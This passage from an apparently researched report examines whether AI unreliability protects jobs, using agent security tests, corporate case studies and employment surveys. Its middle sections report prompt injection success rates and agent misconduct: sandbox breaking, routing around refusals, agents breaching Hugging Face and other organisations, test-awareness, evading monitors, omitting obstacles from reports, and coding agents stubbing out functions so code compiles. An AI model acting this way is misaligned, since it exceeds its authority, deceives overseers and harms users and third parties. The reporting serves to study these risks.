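In all these studies, people chose what to give the AI or could correct what it produced. The results therefore measure only how AI assists workers, and only with the models available at the time. Demirer and colleagues' data on individual tools run to early 2026 and He and colleagues' data end in April, before GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models. Newer models could make assisted workers even faster, or let firms do some tasks without them.

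The study of the software company comes closest to testing unsupervised work, since about a third of the company's pull requests ended up with no human review. But developers still decided what to build and directed the tools. A proper test would release a random sample of AI work without human correction, then follow it long enough to find the mistakes and add up what they cost. No employer in these studies did that, and few would agree to do so with payments or legal advice.

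Measuring how much faster people work with AI is a poor substitute for such a test, because it doesn't show which of the AI's mistakes they catch. A programmer who gets 46% more done with AI might be catching one harmless slip a month, or one mistake a week that would have shut down the product. An employer who wants to do without her needs to know which. The closest figure comes from METR's first trial, in which programmers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, but the models used are now well over a year old.

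## Attacks on agents and unauthorised actions by agents

An agent needs access to accounts and data to work without supervision. To pay forty suppliers, the bookkeeper's software must be able to open her email, read the invoices and use the company's bank account. That access lets it do far more damage than a chatbot that only drafts text.

The damage can happen in three ways. An outsider can *manipulate* the agent, for example by sending an invoice with hidden text that leads it to pay the wrong account. The agent can *overreach* by doing its task in a way nobody authorised, such as using a manager's login when the bank blocks a payment. Or it can make a *damaging mistake*, such as paying $15,000 on an invoice for $1,500.

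A more capable model should misread fewer invoices, but it may also find more ways around a blocked payment. The risk of manipulation depends on how much attackers stand to gain as well as on the model. When the US government requested information on the security of agents, it distinguished attacks, weaknesses planted in advance, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the team behind the reliability study, concentrates on the third. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts is failing to enforce the airline's rules, even though nobody has attacked it. The airline may also be liable, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what its chatbot told a customer. The safety failures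 in ShellBench also happened without an attacker.

### Why average accuracy says little about attacks

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user. It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside text as one stream. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that there is no reliable way to mark which parts of that text are commands and which are only information. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attacker typed into the chat directly, but higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content.

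An accuracy score averages over ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how an agent performs when an attacker looks for the worst case. Even if an agent reads 9,999 of every 10,000 honest invoices correctly, we can infer almost nothing about how it will handle one written to mislead it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a university study of small models in which ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while persistent attackers who aimed at known weak spots succeeded up to 10% of the time.

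Attackers can also try repeatedly. If an agent resists 99% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 malicious emails has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the published figures show by how much:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
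| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a desktop computer, come from VentureBeat. Repeated attempts helped the attackers a great deal in every case, but less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some situations are easier to attack than others, a variation in difficulty that also complicates time horizons. Attacks succeed quickly in some situations and fail in others however often the attacker tries, so a company whose payment system is one of the weak ones is still at risk.

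How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat's figures come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.6, which recorded no successful attack in 200 attempts in a narrow coding setting. In a desktop setting, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with Anthropic's safeguards on.

### How well newer models resist

Most of the comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for their developers. The bottom two rows of the table come from the developers' own tests.

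| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts; Anthropic published the result | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | The same | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan, 1,810 chosen attacks, within 15 attempts; OpenAI published the result | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same attacks | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Anthropic, 129 scenarios in its own software | None |
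| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, single attacks | 0.21% |

The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the first three results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The two sets of Gray Swan results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's than in Anthropic's. If OpenAI's test was harder by the same proportion for every model, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 6% on Anthropic's, three times the rate of Opus 5.

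Resistance to attacks has clearly improved. On the Gray Swan test, the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's models fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The title overstates the evidence, because a browser agent that an attacker could manipulate in 2% of scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of resisting manipulation in all 129 scenarios tested.

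OpenAI's figure of 0.21% deserves less weight than Gray Swan's 8.5%, partly because it counts single attacks and partly because OpenAI trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker that it used for the test. The test therefore partly measures how well the model learned that attacker's methods. In the study that Zorz describes, training on a larger number of attacks left agents easier to manipulate, and he suggests that a large collection may largely repeat the same attack. Gray Swan's test has a related limit, because it replays attacks that people had already found by April 2026, and later attackers will write new ones.

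Few of the testers are fully independent. The paper on Gray Swan's public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also from the British and American government institutes that test AI. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider in simulated office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

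Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. Agents could still be widely used, since companies already rely on employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent invoices. But an attack that works on one company's agent may work on every company that uses the same model, whereas a fraudster has to deceive each bookkeeper separately.

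### Agents that exceed their instructions

Developers also test whether agents take unauthorised actions when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made errors likely. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

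| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The newer model did much better, and telling it to ask permission made little further difference. OpenAI designed the tasks to go wrong, so these rates are higher than a company would see in ordinary work. Still, few employers would give access to a bank account to an assistant who made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% in such a test after being told to ask first.

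Anthropic's tests show a similar improvement. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software. Most of the tasks could not be solved without leaving the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside it in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

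But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rates the risk as low. TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI reporting more signs of such awareness in its newest model. If models behave better when they detect a test, part of the improvement seen in tests won't carry over to real use. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures doesn't show that a model will respect every limit elsewhere.

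### The incidents of 2026

Several agents have exceeded their limits on real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report, adds that OpenAI's models compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that an internal research model never meant for release played the main role. GPT-6 Astra took no part, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*.

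At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The other 92% had none, so a company that tried an agent a few times could easily have seen nothing wrong.

Sceptics can fairly cite these incidents as evidence that companies can't yet trust agents with wide access. The developers know their models better than any customer does, yet failed to contain them. Most of the known breaches happened in security tests where agents had been told to attack something, so they don't show how often an accounting agent would break into another company. But an agent may also try to get around a limit just to finish its task. In one of OpenAI's office tests, where the stakes were mostly low,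 GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish after a warning or a refusal of access in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

The same incidents are poor evidence that AI is incapable, because breaking into a working company's systems takes skill. AI has also shown this skill in controlled tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model got roughly twice the results of the previous version when searching for new flaws. Finance.ua reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in another test. OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity ability as "Critical", the highest level on its scale.

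Both readings are therefore correct. The agents were able to do serious damage and lacked the restraint to avoid it. The incidents are modest evidence for the predictions of superhuman AI, but only in a field where a program can check whether an attack works by running it, much as a program can check a Lean proof.

### How much the incidents slowed development

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and some smaller runs for longer, according to its account of the preparations for GPT-6 Astra. In September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

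OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it did so because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. By then it had cut off the models' access to the internet and resumed training.

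Customers therefore waited between about two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the replacement scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, even a complete two-month halt would set progress back by only half a doubling. Delays of this size could matter for Suleyman's deadline of August 2027, but hardly for Amodei's of 2030.

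The new release doesn't show that OpenAI has solved the problem. TheZvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of its poor reporting. The new model may still report better than GPT-6.1 did, but OpenAI is relying heavily on controls around the model. It expanded its monitoring, strengthened containment during training and tightened access to the least restricted versions.

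Monitoring may become less dependable too. In OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. Results from GDPx, the simulated workplaces on which models had scored badly, are more encouraging. TheZvi quotes SemiAnalysis reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the tasks that test whether a model behaves as it should, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from the model asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data.

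### Which jobs insecurity protects

An agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an instruction hidden in the outside material can make the agent fetch confidential data and pass it on. Meta's rule of thumb is that an agent may operate without supervision if it has any two of these properties, but needs human approval if it has all three.

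The combination is common because it is useful. A customer service agent, for example, needs to read messages, look up orders and reply. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on a review of 100 commercially or publicly available agents, 98% of which had all three properties. In 38% of cases, the agent could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could realistically stop it. The reviewers found independent confirmation for only 17% of the defences they credited.

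If Meta's rule were binding, it would keep people involved in a wide range of office work, including paying suppliers, screening job applications and handling insurance claims. It would protect far less of the work that uses only a company's own records, such as preparing monthly sales reports, although even those records can contain text from outsiders, such as customers' comments. The Princeton researchers think unsupervised agents in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, which no current agent comes close to.

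Companies can reply that they already use insecure software and manage the risk, starting with restricting access. The bookkeeper's company could let the agent prepare payments only to accounts already on file and cap the amount of each payment. Ordinary software can enforce both rules, whatever instructions an invoice contains. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a more general approach from Microsoft, which tracks where information comes from and blocks certain uses of it without relying on the model's judgement. These limits reduce automation somewhat, since a person still has to add new suppliers and approve large payments.

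Companies can also accept some losses. Suppose an agent saves $50,000 a year in wages and receives 20 hostile emails a year, each with a 2% chance of success. It will suffer 0.4 successful attacks a year on average. If payment limits keep each loss to $5,000, attacks cost $2,000 a year and the agent is clearly worthwhile. At $500,000 per loss, they cost $200,000 a year, which is more than the agent saves. Criminals will also send more of these emails once agents control more money.

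Insurance could help a company that can't afford one large loss. But insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, and a new attack on a popular model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers would probably charge more for that risk, or insist on the same restrictions the company hoped to avoid.

Poor security hasn't stopped companies from adopting agents. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) cites a report by the network company Cisco in which most organisations planned to use agents but only 29% said they were ready to secure them. In the review of 100 agents, coding agents ranked eighth of ten types for defence, even though coding is by far the most common business use of AI. Programmers often start using these tools without going through their employer's security checks. The business-process agents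 that would take over clerical work are among the better defended, partly because they use controls that companies built long before AI.

Security problems are therefore an obstacle to automating work in which an agent reads outside material and has sensitive permissions, but they are weak evidence that office jobs in general are safe. Even if a person has to approve every payment, one bookkeeper might do so for dozens of small companies, much as one cashier can supervise several self-service tills.

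## What firms report: cases and surveys

Some companies have already handed whole categories of work to AI and publicly described the results. If one company serves its customers well with half its former staff, AI is good enough for that in at least one setting, but we can't infer how many other companies could do the same.

The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Companies announce their successes, especially if they sell AI or want to impress investors, while unions and journalists look for failures. A firm whose chatbot works moderately well, and which quietly stops replacing people who leave, rarely makes the news. Fortune (2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return on investment, which gives some idea of the ordinary result.

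### Two reversals in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI. Its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called "natural attrition" because Klarna didn't replace people who left. According to Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI*, the company claimed that its chatbots handled two thirds of customer service conversations within their first month and did the work of 700 agents.

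In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality". The company began testing a new group of remote human agents. The retreat was narrower than the headlines implied. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and was "very much still AI-first". ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski later said the change didn't necessarily mean mass rehiring. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors.

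Unreliability is probably only part of the explanation. "Lower quality" could mean wrong answers, or that customers disliked dealing with a machine. Siemiatkowski said it was critical for the brand that a customer can always reach a person, and a more accurate chatbot wouldn't change that.

Klarna's figures also suggest that the chatbot took the easier work. If handling two thirds of the conversations took the work of 700 agents, the remaining third would have needed about 350, assuming the same average work per conversation. Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced agents in 2025. Some of them may have done other work, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the remaining conversations were much longer or harder.

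The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and in August it withdrew the cuts, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, The Market Online reports, but calls increased. Managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

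The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's figures from the start. It says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that members called the claim of falling call volumes "an outright lie", and that it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then apologised and admitted, in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

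It isn't clear that the bot was unreliable. Calls can rise for many reasons, so it might have answered 2,000 a week while staff still had more calls to handle than before. The bank's forecast was wrong whether or not the bot worked. The case involved only 45 people, and it became widely known because their union was willing to go to a tribunal.

Both companies cut staff before they knew how the system would affect their service. In terms of the delegation rule, they knew what their staff cost but guessed at the system's success rate and the cost of its failures. The argument that unreliability protects jobs depends on employers measuring reliability before they cut staff. If they don't, people can lose their jobs to a system that can't do the work, at least until customers complain.

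### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

The most impressive success comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, his set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month. In Zig, programmers must manage memory by hand, and Bun had recurring crashes and memory leaks. Rust rules out many of those bugs automatically.

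He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it into a working program. They fixed those, then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

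The individual agents were unreliable. About two minutes into the main run, several of them began issuing commands that interfered with one another's files. Later, when Sumner wanted all the code to compile, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of the functions that wouldn't. He noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

The project succeeded anyway because the new code was easy to check. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they worked on the new version without changes because they are written in a third language. They checked the code much as Lean checks mathematical proofs, though less reliably. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and his team has since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit this limit even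 though every test had passed.

The 11 days ended when the code passed its tests, well before it was ready for general release. Eight weeks later, after 11 rounds of security review, the new version was still a preview. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check much of what he claims. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found good evidence that it already ran on the new version, as Sumner had said.

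The agents' work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely equates the bill with about one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company, so the AI cost roughly a third of what the three engineers would have earned. He adds that success depended on a motivated engineer who knew the code very well and on an extremely robust set of tests. Few offices have comparable tests for their work. An insurer, for example, can't run a million automatic checks on a new way of handling claims.

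Sumner says his team would never have attempted this project by hand, so no engineer lost a job to it. In this case, the lower cost created new demand for the work. But a company that had already budgeted for such a translation could now hire fewer people to do it.

### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Several technology companies announced much larger job cuts in 2026 and linked them to AI. The payments company Block cut more than 4,000 people, about 40% of its workforce, and the software company Atlassian cut 10%, according to *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). Axios reports that Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify also tied reorganisations to what AI can do, and that Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people.

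These announcements are evidence of displacement only if AI is now doing the work. To produce as much as before with 60% of its staff, Block would need each remaining employee to produce about two thirds more. Even at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by an estimated 46%, and only for developers. Atlassian would need a gain of only about 11%, so AI could account for all of its cut. Block was probably also planning to do less, counting on future improvements, or carrying more staff than it needed.

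The last possibility is that a company cuts staff because it hired too many people in good years, and its managers credit AI rather than admit the mistake. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff.

She also pointed out that AI is expensive and that layoffs can offset the expense. Meta made its cuts after projecting at least $125 billion of AI investment for the year. In that case people would lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even if AI did none of their work. But even if each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $500,000 a year, laying them off would save only $4 billion, or about 3% of the investment. The cuts may still help reassure shareholders that the company is controlling its other costs.

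Outsiders usually can't tell these explanations apart, because a company that cuts staff for several reasons can truthfully mention only one. The most informative evidence would come later, if the company refilled the positions or reported how much of the old work its software was doing. Employers attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, 4.5% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose count Angelo cites. The number of jobs cut because of AI could be lower, because AI is a convenient excuse, or higher, because reductions like Klarna's involve no layoffs.

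### What finance chiefs expect

Surveys avoid some of these problems, since executives who answer in confidence have less reason to impress anyone. The most detailed one on employment, by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, covers American financial executives. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) gave the first results in March, and *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) revised them in May. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people at all levels of organisations every year, as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes. People Matters reports on a third survey, from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

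| Survey | Who answered | What they reported about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke and the Federal Reserve, November 2025 to January 2026 | 734 financial executives in the US | 44% named roles that AI had replaced or would replace; expected net loss in 2026 of under 0.4% of jobs |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 14% said AI had reduced headcount in the past year; 39% expected it to in the next |
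| National Bureau of Economic Research, revised March 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | More than 90% saw no measurable effect on employment in three years |

Finance chiefs in one survey had to describe, in their own words and with no time frame, the roles of "employees that were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". Half wrote that there were none, and 6% weren't sure. Angelo, among others, presents the remaining 44% as the share who plan AI layoffs, but that figure would include an executive who wrote "data entry" even if the company had moved those clerks to other work.

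The estimate of job losses comes from a separate question about how AI would change total employment over the next 12 months. Firms with at least 500 employees expected an average fall of 0.7%, and smaller firms expected a very slight rise. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues calculate a net loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000.

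These estimates are less precise than they look because executives chose from bands and could not report an expected cut of half a percent. The researchers counted the band for a fall of 1 to 5% as 3%, so an average fall of 0.7% among large firms could mean that about a quarter of them chose that band and the rest expected no change.

Angelo divides the 502,000 by the 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025 and concludes that AI layoffs would rise ninefold. But the 502,000 is a net change in jobs, not a count of layoffs. It includes positions that firms leave empty and subtracts any that AI leads them to add.

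Losing half a million jobs would still be far short of what Amodei predicted. If the losses continued at that pace until 2030, they would add up to about 2% of American jobs. But the executives answered before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra and were asked to look only one year ahead.

The losses would fall mainly on clerks. Executives expected the share of their employees in routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points by 2028, from 19% in the average firm, so about one clerical job in ten would disappear. Firms that invested more in AI were more likely to expect this decline. But the survey question, printed in Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), covers only the expected mix of staff and doesn't mention AI, so some of the decline may have other causes.

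The executives were much less pessimistic about the professions in Suleyman's forecast. Baslandze and colleagues counted how often they described AI as replacing work in each field and how often as enhancing it:

| Occupations | Mentions of replacement for each mention of enhancement |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.0 |
| Business and financial, including accountants | 0.83 |
| Computer and information technology | 0.60 |
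| Legal | 0.47 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |

Replacement came up twice as often as enhancement for bookkeeping and clerical work, while for legal work it was the other way round. Executives may underestimate how replaceable managers are, since most executives are managers themselves, but they have no such reason to protect lawyers. The ratios don't show how many jobs are involved, because one mention could refer to a single clerk or to a department of hundreds.

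### Expected cuts and actual cuts

Baslandze and colleagues compared finance chiefs' past forecasts with results and found that their predictions of their own firms' sales, prices, wages and costs were close on average. Executives have watched those quantities for years, but they have much less experience of how AI affects headcount.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, and two thirds reported little or no change. Even so, 39% now expect reductions in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as before, about 17% will see them.

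The comparison isn't exact, since different people may have answered each time, and some of the expected cuts may still come. But it suggests that people at ordinary companies overestimated how quickly AI would cut jobs, as Altman did. The finance chiefs' figure of half a million may be too high for the same reason.

Use of AI has spread quickly among large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. But respondents count as scaling agents if they do so in at least one business function, so a large insurer that uses agents throughout its IT department and nowhere else would be among the 40%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that no more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents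 in any single function.

Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attribute any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, and 6% call the effect significant and put it at 5% of profit or more. Yet 80% say AI has made them personally more productive. This gap resembles the one Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released. It may also mean that people overestimate their own gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Many respondents also lack the information to judge how AI affects the whole company's profit.

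The finance chiefs' answers showed a similar gap. They said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind real improvements, as it did with earlier computers. The implied gain rises to 1.8% in 2026, which fits their explanation, but that figure is a forecast.

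Surveys of this kind also miss job losses at other companies. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. Any resulting job losses would be at the software supplier, and the firm that answered the survey would correctly report no change in its own headcount.

### Why firms hold back

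More than 40% of the finance chiefs' firms had spent nothing on AI in the year before the survey. The researchers asked them why and let them choose several reasons:

| Reason offered | Share of firms that hadn't invested |
|---|---|
| AI isn't a mature enough technology yet | 42% |
| Workers aren't adequately trained | 36% |
| Privacy or security | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge about what AI can do | 33% |
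| AI doesn't apply to the business | 21% |
| Too expensive | 18% |
| Bias | 14% |
| Lack of data | 11% |
| Earlier use didn't meet expectations | 7% |
| Laws or regulations | 4% |

Immaturity came first, which gives the sceptics some support. But an executive might call AI immature because it makes unpredictable errors, because it can't yet do the work at all, or because she would rather let other firms experiment first. The list had no separate option for errors or for the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, so we can't rank either. Security ranked level with training and well ahead of cost. Baslandze and colleagues label the answer that 33% of executives ticked "uncertain capabilities", which sounds like doubt about the technology, but the statement was about the executives' own lack of knowledge.

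A firm that has never used AI can't know much about its failure rate, so these answers mostly explain why firms delay starting. They are weaker evidence about why firms that already use AI don't automate more. The finance chiefs did find AI less helpful for high-stakes work that depends on judging an individual case, such as tax strategy or advice on mergers. The delegation rule predicts this for work in which a missed error is very expensive.

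Despite their doubts, 59% of the firms invested in AI in 2025, and 85% planned to in 2026. The median firm had 118 employees, but the median planned budget was only $35,000 for the year, mostly for subscriptions, services and training. A firm can far more easily buy AI assistants for its existing staff with that sum than replace them. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms that had already invested to rate their motives from 0 to 4, reducing labour costs averaged 2.0, well below the 2.9 for more efficient production.

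Cost becomes a larger obstacle for firms that use AI heavily. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had constrained their use of AI. Axios reports that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up his 2026 IT budget on AI when the chief operating officer said the costs were getting "harder to justify". Microsoft was winding down some of its Claude Code licences, which Fortune attributed to their cost.

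Cost and unreliability are harder to separate than these answers suggest. An agent that needs three attempts at a task costs three times as much to run, and each reviewing agent adds to the cost, as it did in the Bun project. Executives also see the AI company's invoice every month, while the hours their staff spend checking and correcting the output are spread across the payroll. They may therefore blame the price when part of the problem is the error rate.

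## What employment data show

Payroll records and official statistics count workers directly, so they don't depend on what executives believe AI is doing to their staff. But they don't record why a company hired someone or left a position empty. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, so mass job loss has not happened yet. It is much harder to tell whether AI has put a smaller group of people out of work.

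### Comparing occupations by exposure

Researchers usually start from *exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. One common measure uses GPT-4's ratings of tasks from a government list of what each occupation involves. Another counts how often people use Claude for those tasks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* cites an estimate that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers and more than half the tasks of about 19%, but these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

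The researchers then rank occupations by exposure and compare how employment has changed in the most and least exposed ones since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The difference measures AI's effect only if nothing else affected the most exposed occupations more than the least exposed ones over the same period, and several things did. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. Many had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Millions of office workers had begun working from home, which electricians and cleaners can't do.

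*Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy, finds that from 2005 to 2023 employment grew faster in occupations more exposed to AI. An exposed occupation that now grows only as fast as the rest may therefore have slowed.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026.

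One study finds no widespread job displacement from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in its sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Several earlier studies it cites reached the same conclusion, including one led by Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the more exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 they employed in 2022. They employed 89, or 19% fewer. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

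By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by about four percentage points in 11 months. The headline figures in the study's earlier versions, 13% and 16%, came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

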